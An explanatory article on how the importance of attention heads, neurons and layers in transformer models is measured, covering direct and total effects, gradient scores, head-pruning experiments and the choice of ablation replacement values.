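# How the importance of attention heads and other neural network components is measured

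## What an importance score measures

An importance score is a number that describes how much one part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. Researchers score attention heads, neurons, whole layers and learned features, and a component is any part they can score separately. Engineers use the scores to decide which components to remove to make a model smaller and cheaper. People who study how models work use them to find the components behind a particular behaviour, such as completing a factual statement, and to test explanations of that behaviour. Training a large language model sets billions of numbers, none of them labelled, so it helps to know which parts matter before studying any part closely.

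### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. These layers contain two kinds of components.

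Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by the weights and by a matrix of its own, and adds up the results. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons.

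A head's attention weights are an unreliable measure of its importance, though early work often used them as one. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers found very different attention patterns that gave the same predictions, and heads with high average weights that they could remove with almost no effect. The weights also leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on one token and still add almost nothing to the output.

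What makes separate scores possible is the way the parts combine. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described each position as having a residual stream, a running sum to which every head and every MLP layer adds its output. After the last layer the stream at the final position is

$$z = x + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} m_l$$

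where $x$ is the token's original vector, $a_h$ the output of head $h$ and $m_l$ the output of MLP layer $l$. The usual presentation of a transformer hides this sum, because it joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the joined vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the arithmetic comes out the same. So a researcher can delete one head and leave its neighbours in the same layer untouched.

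The last step multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Signals in this arrangement run one way, from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so the network is a graph without loops. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) treats such a network as a causal model in which an intervention replaces the rule that computes a value with a constant. A causal model without loops has exactly one solution, so overwriting a head's output and running the rest of the network produces exactly one new output. Unlike most researchers in medicine or economics, the experimenter also knows every causal link in advance, can record every intermediate value and can repeat the experiment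 as often as she likes.

### Four choices behind every score

Computing an importance score requires choosing which component to alter, what to measure at the output, which inputs to run, and what to compare the component's normal output with. In *The Hydra Effect*, for example, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored whole attention and MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured the logit of the token that the model ranked highest, minus the average of all the logits. They ran 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and compared each layer's normal output with its outputs on 15 other prompts from the collection.

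Changing any of these choices can change the ranking. For example, a layer can score close to zero because two of its heads push the same logit in opposite directions, while a study that scores each head separately would rank both high. Scoring smaller components takes more work, though. According to *DASC* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 69 layers of linear attention (a variant of attention that takes less compute) with 96 heads in each. That makes 6,624 heads to score, and scoring neurons would add more components.

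A single logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues subtracted the average logit, and many other studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. The logit difference also leaves out any effect that the two tokens share. A head that raises the logits of all personal names equally gets a high score if the measure is the logit of "Mary", but a score of zero if the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Researchers also measure changes in probability, in the whole distribution over next tokens, or in the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

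A component's importance score depends on the inputs used to measure it. For example, a head that helps to close brackets may do nothing in a sentence without any. The score also depends on the baseline that the component's output is compared with, which may be zero, an average output or the output on another prompt. Replacing a component's output with an uninformative value is called ablation, and each of these baselines gives a different kind of ablation.

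### Total, direct and indirect effect

Besides making these four choices, a researcher must decide whether the rest of the network can respond when the component changes. A network of three components is enough to show how much the importance score depends on this decision.

Component P outputs $p = 2$ on a given input. Component Q is a backup that outputs $q = 0.5 \cdot \max(0,\, 1.5 - p)$, which is zero when $p$ is at least 1.5 and grows as $p$ falls below that. Component R is a suppressor that outputs $r = -0.5p$, so it always cancels half of P's output. The network's output is the sum $y = p + q + r$, which stands in for a logit. With $p = 2$, the backup outputs 0, the suppressor outputs −1, and $y = 1$.

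| Run | p | q | r | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | |
| p becomes 0, Q and R respond | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| p becomes 0, Q and R keep their normal values | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| p stays 2, Q and R behave as if p were 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | +1.75 |

McGrath and colleagues take the names for these changes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a paper that applies the same distinction to the successive actions of an AI agent, traces the idea of a direct effect to Robins and Greenland and its later formal treatment to Judea Pearl. Write $Y(z, m)$ for the output when the component has the value $z$ and all the other components have the values $m$. Let $z$ and $m$ be the values in the normal run, $z'$ the replacement, and $m'$ the values that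 the other components take once they have responded to $z'$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m)$$
$$\text{direct effect} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(z, m') - Y(z, m)$$

P's total effect is a drop of 0.25, and its direct effect is a drop of 2, eight times as much. Both numbers are valid. The total effect measures how much worse the network gets when P is deleted, which is what an engineer would want to know before deleting it. The direct effect measures how much of the output came straight from P in the original run. Q contributed nothing in that run, so it seems odd to give P a lower score because Q would have partly compensated for its deletion. But it would be just as odd to tell the engineer that deleting P causes a drop of 2 when the drop is 0.25.

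The indirect effect is the rise of 1.75 caused by the changes in Q and R alone. Q contributes 0.75 by compensating, a small case of self-repair, and R contributes the other 1 because it no longer suppresses anything. McGrath and colleagues separate these mechanisms using two even simpler networks, one with a backup and one with an eraser. In both, the total effect of the altered component is exactly zero.

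In the small network, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (−2 + 1.75 = −0.25). *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) gives this sum for linear models in which the cause and the intermediate variables do not interact. Q is not linear, but the sum still holds because Q's output is added to P's. When components multiply or rescale one another, the effects may not add up to the total. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect, but the sum is then true by definition and provides no evidence about the network.

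The same network also shows how much a score depends on the input. Suppose another input makes P output 1. Then $q = 0.25$, $r = -0.5$ and $y = 0.75$. Setting $p$ to 0 leaves $y$ at 0.75, so the total effect of P is now zero, while its direct effect is a drop of 1. A ranking by total effect on this input would put P at the bottom.

The architecture of a transformer prevents some components from having a direct effect. The next-token logits are computed from the residual stream at the final position, and a head's output at an earlier position can reach that stream only through an attention head in a later layer. A head that affects the logits only through its output at earlier positions can therefore have a large total effect but a direct effect of zero.

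### Reading the direct effect off a logit

Total effects are expensive, since each one takes at least one extra run of the network. Direct effects on a logit come almost free because the residual stream is a sum. One complication stands in the way. Before the unembedding, a transformer normalises the stream: it divides $z$ by a factor $\sigma$, in most recent models the root mean square of the entries of $z$, and multiplies by a diagonal matrix of learned gains $G$. With the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the logits are

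$$\text{logits} = \frac{z}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U$$

Now keep $\sigma$ at the value it had in the normal run. Everything left is linear, and since $z$ is a sum of component outputs, the logit of a token $w$ splits into one term for each component. The term for a component with output $c$ is

$$\frac{c}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U[w]$$

where $W_U[w]$ is the column of $W_U$ for that token. Replacing $c$ with zero, and leaving all else as it was, lowers the logit by exactly this amount. McGrath and colleagues derive the equivalence step by step; Ferrando and colleagues give the method its common name, direct logit attribution. For a logit difference one uses the column of the right token minus the column of the wrong one. A single run then yields the direct effect of every head and every MLP layer. Applied to the small network, where there is nothing to normalise, the reading gives 2 for P, 0 for Q and −1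 for R, which add up to the output of 1.

Because $\sigma$ is kept fixed, the direct reading misses any effect a head has on a logit by changing the length of the whole stream. For example, a stream might have only two entries, (3, 4), to which one head contributed (0, 4), and a token's logit might depend only on the first entry. The direct reading gives the head a score of zero for that token. But removing the head leaves (3, 0), which lowers the stream's root mean square from about 3.54 to 2.12 and raises the token's logit from 0.85 to 1.41.

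In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two calculations for every head of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, on 1,000 sequences of text. On average, the effect calculated with a fixed factor differed from the recomputed effect by 49% of the recomputed effect's typical size, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model to use a constant instead of the computed factor, and the gap necessarily fell to zero. Whether the 49% counts as an error is partly a matter of definition, since a direct effect can be defined as one that keeps $\sigma$ fixed. But for some heads, the fixed-factor calculation is a poor predictor of what happens when the head's output is removed from the final sum.

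Direct readings seem to preserve the order of the components better than the sizes of their effects. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked the neurons of one MLP layer and found that direct readings gave nearly the same results as measured direct effects, except for the magnitudes. This is modest support because it covers only one layer on one task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly ranks heads by a direct reading but does not assume that the readings add up to the true effect of an intervention.

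Some newer models also complicate the sum itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that have several parallel residual streams and mix them between layers, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) concerns a design that replaces the plain sum with one that puts learned weights on the earlier outputs. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with four mixed streams. They note that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and so do not carry over directly. In their ablations, they froze the mixing matrices at their values from a normal run, much as the direct reading freezes $\sigma$.

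### Three families of score

Removal methods replace a component's output, run the rest of the network and record the change in the output measure. If everything downstream can respond, this change is the component's total effect. Gradient methods estimate such changes from the gradient of the output measure with respect to the component's output. For example, *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) multiplies each head's output by the gradient of the loss and averages the absolute value over the data. Backward propagation methods start from the output score and divide it among the components layer by layer, using fixed rules that keep the total constant.

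## Removing attention heads from translation models and BERT

Much of the later work on scoring attention heads builds on two studies published in May 2019. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without training them further. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, continued training their models with a penalty that reduced the number of heads. Both teams could remove many heads with little loss in performance. The share ranged from 20% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the kind of head and whether the rest of the network could adjust.

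Both teams worked with translation models, which have one stack of layers, the encoder, that processes the source sentence and another, the decoder, that generates the translation one token at a time. Encoder heads move information between source tokens in both directions. Decoder heads bring in information from the translation generated so far, and encoder-decoder heads carry information from the source sentence to the translation.

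### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues used a large English–French translation model with six layers and 16 heads of each kind per layer, 288 in all. They measured its quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. They also fine-tuned BERT, an encoder-only model from Google with 12 layers of 12 heads, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

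Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero, then measured quality on a test set. Of the 96 encoder heads in the translation model, only eight changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.01) when removed, and removing four of those eight raised the score. The intact model scored 36.05, and the most damaging single removal lowered the score by 0.53. With 96 tests at this threshold, about one head would be expected to appear significant by chance.

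Next they removed all the heads in a layer except the one that did best alone. This caused no significant loss in performance for any layer of BERT. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. Choosing the best head on the same data used to measure performance makes the result look better than it should, so they repeated the experiment with separate data for the choice. There was again no significant loss for BERT, but there was for half of the translation model's layers.

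The effects of removing single heads were reasonably consistent across domains, with effects on test sets from other domains correlating with the original ones at more than 0.5 in both models. But each of these experiments altered only one layer, so none of them measured how many heads can be removed from the whole model at once.

### A score from one backward pass

BERT's 144 heads have $2^{144}$ possible subsets, too many to test, so Michel and colleagues used gradients to choose the order in which to remove heads from the whole model. They multiplied the output $a_h$ of each head by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the head is removed. If $L(\xi_h)$ is the loss on one input with all the other masks at 1, zero ablation of the head changes the loss by $L(0) - L(1)$.

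The derivative at $\xi_h = 1$ says how fast the loss changes as the mask starts to close. Extending that slope in a straight line all the way to zero gives the first-order Taylor estimate

$$L(0) - L(1) \approx (0 - 1)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The mask affects the loss only through the product $u = \xi_h a_h$, which the head passes on to the rest of the network. By the chain rule,

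$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = a_h^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = a_h^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h} \quad \text{at } \xi_h = 1$$

This is an inner product: multiply each entry of the head's output by the rate at which the loss changes with that entry, and add up the results. The score is the average of its absolute value over the data,

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| a_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_h(x)} \right|$$

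One forward and one backward pass over the data give the scores for all the heads at once, while ablation needs a separate run for each head.

Because of the absolute value, $I_h$ can be large even when removing a head leaves the average loss unchanged. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 0.2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. An ablation score based on the average loss is zero, but $I_h$ is about 0.2. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because, without it, large positive and negative contributions from different inputs cancel out. They also divided the scores in each layer by the Euclidean length of that layer's vector of scores. A normalized score measures a head's importance relative to the other heads in its layer and no longer estimates a change in loss.

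The straight line can miss the target badly. In the small network from the previous section, component P outputs 2, a suppressor cancels half of that, and a backup starts up when P's output falls below 1.5. With a mask $\xi$ on P, the network's output is

$$y = \xi + 0.5\,\max(0,\ 1.5 - 2\xi)$$

At $\xi = 1$ the slope is 1, so the first-order estimate of removing P is a drop of 1, but the real drop is 0.25. The output falls at that rate only until $\xi = 0.75$, when the backup starts and makes up for every further loss. The estimate includes the suppressor's response, because the suppressor is already active at $\xi = 1$, but not the backup's.

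The derivation goes back to 1989, when Mozer and Smolensky used it in *Skeletonization* to trim small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, but judged this too slow to compute for every unit. So they gave each unit a coefficient $\alpha$, which plays the same role as Michel's mask. As the coefficient's value $\gamma$ approaches 1, the difference quotient $(E(\gamma) - E(1))/(\gamma - 1)$ approaches the derivative of the error. They assumed that the quotient was still close to this derivative at $\gamma = 0$, where the unit is removed, which gives an estimated relevance of $-\partial E / \partial \alpha$. In a test with four inputs, of which the network needed only one, actual removal gave that input a relevance of 5.36 and the estimate gave 0.46, but both ranked it well ahead of the rest.

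Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error function could reverse a ranking. They trained networks with two hidden units on a rule with one exception. One unit handled the rule, which covered 15 of the 16 cases, and the other handled the exception. With the absolute error, the rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The slope of the squared error approaches zero as an output nears its target. The networks learned the exception last, so the cases they had already learned contributed little to the relevance scores. The slope of a language model's cross-entropy loss with respect to the right token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that token's probability, so it also approaches zero as the prediction improves. Inputs that the model predicts confidently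 and correctly therefore add little to a gradient score.

### What a pruning curve tests

A pruning curve plots a model's quality against the share of heads removed, starting with those that have the lowest importance scores. Michel and colleagues removed 10% of the heads at each step, without retraining. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before quality fell noticeably, but removing more made quality drop sharply. The share that could be removed also depended on the task. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads when fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and about 50% on two other language tasks.

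Removing half of BERT's heads made it 17.5% faster on large batches of text, but only 1.9% faster on one example at a time.

Of its three kinds of attention, the translation model depended most on encoder-decoder attention. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the encoder heads or 20% of the decoder heads left. After the first two rounds of training, a smaller German–English model lost quality in proportion to the number of heads removed, whatever their scores. From the tenth round on, it could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score. The heads had apparently divided into important and unimportant ones early in training.

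To validate a score, researchers have to show that removing heads in its order does less harm than removing them in other orders. A flat start to the curve is not enough, because almost any order may do little harm at first in a network with many spare heads. Michel and colleagues found that their gradient order did better than the order given by single-head ablations, which is surprising because the gradient score only estimates the effect of ablation. One likely reason is that most single-head ablations changed accuracy or BLEU so little that their order was partly chance, while gradients pick up small changes in the loss. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) later compared both rankings with a third, based on crediting individual attention weights, and found the third competitive with the gradient ranking.

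A fuller version of the test also removes heads in random order and in reverse order. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* ran this version in 2026 on a transformer with 48 heads that classifies the rows of tables. The team trained it on 40 datasets and measured the results after removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 heads, which makes 160 comparisons. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first gave the best result in 116 of them, random removal in 33 and removing the highest-scoring heads first in 11. If the scores carried no information, each order would win about 53 times. The scores are therefore informative here, but another order did better in more than a quarter of the comparisons. The positions of the important heads also differed between datasets, so a ranking from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

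Even a good curve is weak evidence that any single head's score is accurate. Swapping two heads near the bottom of the ranking leaves most of the curve unchanged, and the curve shows the results of only one of an enormous number of possible removal orders.

### Learning which heads to close

An engineer ranks heads using the intact model but then applies the ranking to models that are already missing other heads. Voita and colleagues avoided this mismatch by selecting the whole set of heads together during training. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$, a single number that does not depend on the input sentence. Ideally, the training objective would penalize the number of gates above zero, but that number changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient.

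So they made each gate random during training. Its value came from a distribution between 0 and 1 that has some probability of being exactly 0 and some of being exactly 1, and training could shift these probabilities through a parameter $\phi_i$. The expected number of open gates changes smoothly with these parameters, so it can stand in for the count:

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{translation}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big)$$

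Here $\theta$ denotes the network's ordinary weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a head, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. Nearly all gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the team could delete the closed heads and run the rest as an ordinary transformer.

Their models had six layers with eight heads of each kind per layer. The main experiment used two English–Russian models, one trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from the data of WMT, a translation competition, and the other on 6 million pairs of film subtitles. They added gates to only the 48 encoder heads of each trained model, then continued training the encoder. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of the closed heads. The WMT model scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with ten of the 48 heads left. The subtitle model lost 0.25 BLEU when only four were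 left.

Voita and colleagues had first classified the heads by their attention patterns to find out which kinds remained after pruning, concentrating on heads that relevance propagation ranked highly. Positional heads put their largest weight on the token just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than a guess based on distance would. One head in the first layer gave more weight to the rarest words in the sentence. When the subtitle model had been pruned to 17 heads, all of these functions were still present, and the specialised heads were the last to be removed. The study reports that positional heads are among the most important, although Kadem and Zheng's review states that it found them to be among the least important.

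The team then put gates on the heads in all three kinds of attention and trained all of the model's parameters. They also trained new models from scratch with the same heads that the pruned WMT models had kept.

| Heads kept in total | Encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder heads | BLEU trained from scratch | BLEU after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (full model) | 48 of each | | 29.6 |
| 75 | 14, 31 and 30 | 29.47 | 29.62 |
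| 58 | 12, 21 and 25 | 28.95 | 29.36 |
| 36 | 8, 13 and 15 | 28.56 | 29.06 |
| 26 | 5, 9 and 12 | 28.41 | 28.90 |

The smallest pruned model in the table has 26 of the original 144 heads and scores 0.7 BLEU lower than the full model. Training removed the encoder heads first and tended to keep the encoder-decoder heads. Michel and colleagues had also found that translation depends most on the encoder-decoder heads, using a different method and target language, so this is one of the better-supported results about which heads matter in a translation model.

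### Removable heads and idle heads

The experiments do not show that the 38 encoder heads removed from the WMT model did nothing. As Kadem and Zheng point out, two heads may do the same job, in which case removing either one has little effect but removing both lowers performance a lot. A head may also matter only for inputs that are rare in the test set, or for a quality that BLEU does not capture.

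Removing heads may harm a model less if the model is trained further. With about a fifth of its encoder heads left and no retraining, Michel's translation model fell from 36 to around 30 BLEU. Voita's model kept a similar share of its encoder heads but was trained further, and it lost only 0.15 BLEU. The models, languages and ways of choosing heads all differ, so the comparison is rough, but the size of the difference suggests that the remaining parts of Voita's model had learned to do work that the missing heads used to do. Voita and colleagues saw direct signs of this as the number of heads shrank. Some functions moved to other heads, and heads that had been positional began to track syntactic relations as well.

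*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues that defining a head's importance with the other heads held fixed can lead to different conclusions about the same network than defining it with the other heads allowed to adapt. If the remaining heads change a great deal during retraining, they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads. Finding that they are important and easy to interpret then shows little about the heads of the original model.

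A head can also be useful during training but removable afterwards. Voita and colleagues found that models trained from scratch scored 0.15 to 0.5 BLEU lower on the WMT data than pruned models with the same heads. Mozer and Smolensky found a similar effect in 1989. Networks with four hidden units failed to learn a small logic task in 17% of runs, but networks that started with eight units and were cut to four, one unit at a time with retraining after each cut, solved it every time.

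Further training does not always fully restore performance, though. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), researchers used the mask-gradient score once, early in a language model's training, to choose a quarter of the heads to remove, then continued training. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, ended at 22.87, compared with 22.56 for models that kept all their heads and 23.02 when the heads to remove were chosen by a variance criterion.

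*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows that removable heads can be surplus in a simplified model, where the relevant information depends on a known number of hidden features. If the model has $H$ heads and $F$ features, roughly $H - F$ heads can be removed without a significant loss, leaving about one head per feature. In a real language model the number of features is unknown, so this calculation cannot distinguish a surplus head from one that other heads have learned to replace.

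### Pruning reasoning models

By 2026 researchers were using the same scores to shrink models that write out their reasoning before answering. This is a harder test than classifying a sentence because errors can build up over hundreds of generated tokens. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) returned to single-head zero ablation, masking each head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and recording the rise in loss on school mathematics, commonsense and science questions.

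They split these questions into three or five separate subsets, computed a score on each, and took the median, because masking a head occasionally makes the loss shoot up on a few examples. Subset scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.31 but a median of 0.02. They report, without giving figures, that rankings based on the mean were less stable in development runs and sometimes led to large drops in accuracy. Gradient scores have a similar weakness. In *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023), the ranking of heads in a summarisation model changed with the random seed and the learning rate, and the researchers averaged over training runs. Taking the median can also discard useful evidence along with the noise, since a spike may come from a question that really needs the head.

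Sheth and colleagues pruned individual weights because they found deleting whole heads brittle. They converted each head's score to a factor between 1 and 10, multiplied the size of every weight in the head by that factor, and set the weights with the smallest products across the network to zero. For weights in the MLP layers, they used the average factor of the heads in the same layer. With 20% of the weights removed, Llama-3 answered 70.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% after pruning with Wanda, a standard method that does not measure the effect of heads. Wanda did better on mathematics, with 72.1% against 65.4%. With 50% of the weights removed, Llama-3's perplexity rose to 428 with the new method, compared with 56 with Wanda. The team attributes this to the new method's crude treatment of the MLP layers.

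Some of these scores may be unreliable. Llama-3 pruned with Wanda scored 59.5% on mathematics with a tenth of its weights removed and 72.1% with a fifth removed. Removing more weights should not normally raise the score by 12 points, so noise or the way the test extracts the final answer may also explain some of the differences between the methods.

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) examined how such scores depend on the tokens used to measure the loss. He scored the heads of four Qwen-based models by ablation on correctly solved mathematics problems. Measuring the loss on the final answer gave almost no usable signal, because the written reasoning usually contains the answer already and the model only has to copy it. The loss on those tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 before ablation. In the two models that had learned to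 reason from a larger model's outputs, a single head accounted for over 96% of the total score, and the order of the others was close to arbitrary.

Mishra then pruned the models using rankings based on either the answer tokens or the reasoning tokens. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one, averaged over five random samples of calibration problems. The answer-based ranking did worse in every sample. The two 7-billion-parameter models were tested on only three samples each, and the results varied too much to show which ranking was better. In one of these models, the answer-based ranking gave lower accuracy on average but also a lower loss on the reasoning text, so a check based on perplexity alone would have favored the less accurate ranking.

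Even with the better ranking, accuracy held up at first and then fell steeply. The four models had lost half their accuracy by the time 12–15% of their heads were removed, whereas BERT could lose 40% without noticeable harm. In a preliminary test, removing just the top-scoring head cut one small model's accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, partly because removing a single randomly chosen head from a larger model lowered its accuracy by 45 points. The ranking also measured a milder change than the pruned models underwent, because Mishra scored each head by replacing its output with its average over the calibration data but pruned it by setting its weights to zero.

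## How the replacement value changes the score

A hobbyist's experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, shows how much a score can depend on the value that replaces a head's output. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a learned set, which here had about 16,000. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a word or phrase within a short stretch of text. The experimenter ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences, each with a pair of tokens A and B followed later by a second A, and ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing it with the head's average output over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%.

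Head 3 appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but under mean ablation no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. This example covers one feature in one layer of one model, so it shows that the choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion, but not how often that happens. The two methods sometimes agreed in this model, as when ablating head 6 cut another feature by about 30% with either method. Head 3 may still matter despite the mean ablation result. Every sequence contained a repetition, so the head's average output may signal a repetition, and mean ablation would then leave that signal in place.

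### Five replacement values

Let $a(x)$ be a component's normal output on input $x$, $M(x)$ the model's prediction, and $M(x; v)$ its prediction when $v$ replaces $a(x)$ and everything downstream responds. If $L$ measures how far apart two predictions are, the score is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; v),\, M(x)\big)$$

The kinds of ablation differ only in $v$. In the table, $x'$ is another input drawn at random from the same collection, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

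| Ablation | New value $v$ | What it removes | What it may wrongly insert | Does the value occur in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The average output and all variation around it | Whatever zero happens to signal to later layers | Almost never |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$ | Only the variation | A blend that may fit no real input | Not necessarily |
| Noise | $a(x) + \varepsilon$ | Part of the information, more as $\sigma$ grows | Random signals | Rarely, if the noise is large |
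| Resample | $a(x')$ | All information about the current input | Specific information about another input | Yes, but not alongside the other components' values |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest $\Delta$ | All information about the current input | As little as any constant can | Not necessarily |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains why zero and mean ablation give different results by splitting a head's output into a constant part $\mu$ and a part $\delta(x)$ that varies with the input, so that $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose component P in the small network of P, Q and R outputs 2 on every input. Zero ablation of P lowers the network's output from 1 to 0.75, but mean, resample and optimal ablation change nothing, because P carries no information about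 the input.

Now suppose P outputs 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, so the network outputs 1 and 2. If $L$ is the squared change in the output, P scores 0.81 under zero ablation, 0.5 under resample ablation and 0.25 under mean ablation. Mean ablation always moves the output halfway towards the other value. Resample ablation leaves the output unchanged half of the time and otherwise moves it all the way, which gives a higher score because squaring gives more weight to large changes.

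An average used as the replacement value can still identify a particular prompt. Researchers often compute a separate average for each token position, and if only one prompt in the collection is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, avoid this by computing a single average over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

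### Values that never occur in training

Training adjusts later layers only to the values they receive, and a head's output is almost never exactly zero. Huang (2026) notes in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that part of the damage from zero ablation may therefore come from giving later layers an unfamiliar value rather than from removing the head's computation.

Resample ablation also has this problem. The component does produce the inserted value on some input, but the other components still carry information about the original input, so the combination is new. Li and Janson argue that nearly every intervention on an internal component has this problem, because the neurons of a layer almost determine one another's values, and changing one of them creates a combination that the network would never produce by itself. If they are right, being outside the training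 distribution can't be enough to disqualify a method. Its validity depends on whether this makes the later computation go wrong.

One remedy is dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training. Later layers can then learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that dropout changes the model under study and rewards it for spreading the same work over many components, which makes it harder to identify which components do that work.

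For components with large effects, the choice of replacement value may matter less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by about 6%. But the study used zero ablation throughout its main work, so this comparison can't reveal heads that only mean ablation would have identified. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

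Swapping in a component's output on another input can also give a different score from deleting its output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared these three methods in GPT-2 small on prompts that call for a fact. The first MLP layer ranked highest with all three methods. For the two groups of components the paper examined most closely, swapping had a larger effect than either form of deletion, but the size of the difference depended on which form was used.

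All of these comparisons assume that the code overwrites the right activations. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from correct ablations, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

### Noise and causal tracing

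The best-known use of noise is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls facts. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. The first run was normal, and given a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicted "Seattle". In the second run they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, which usually made the model's prediction wrong. In the third run they kept the same noise but restored one internal state to its value from the normal run.

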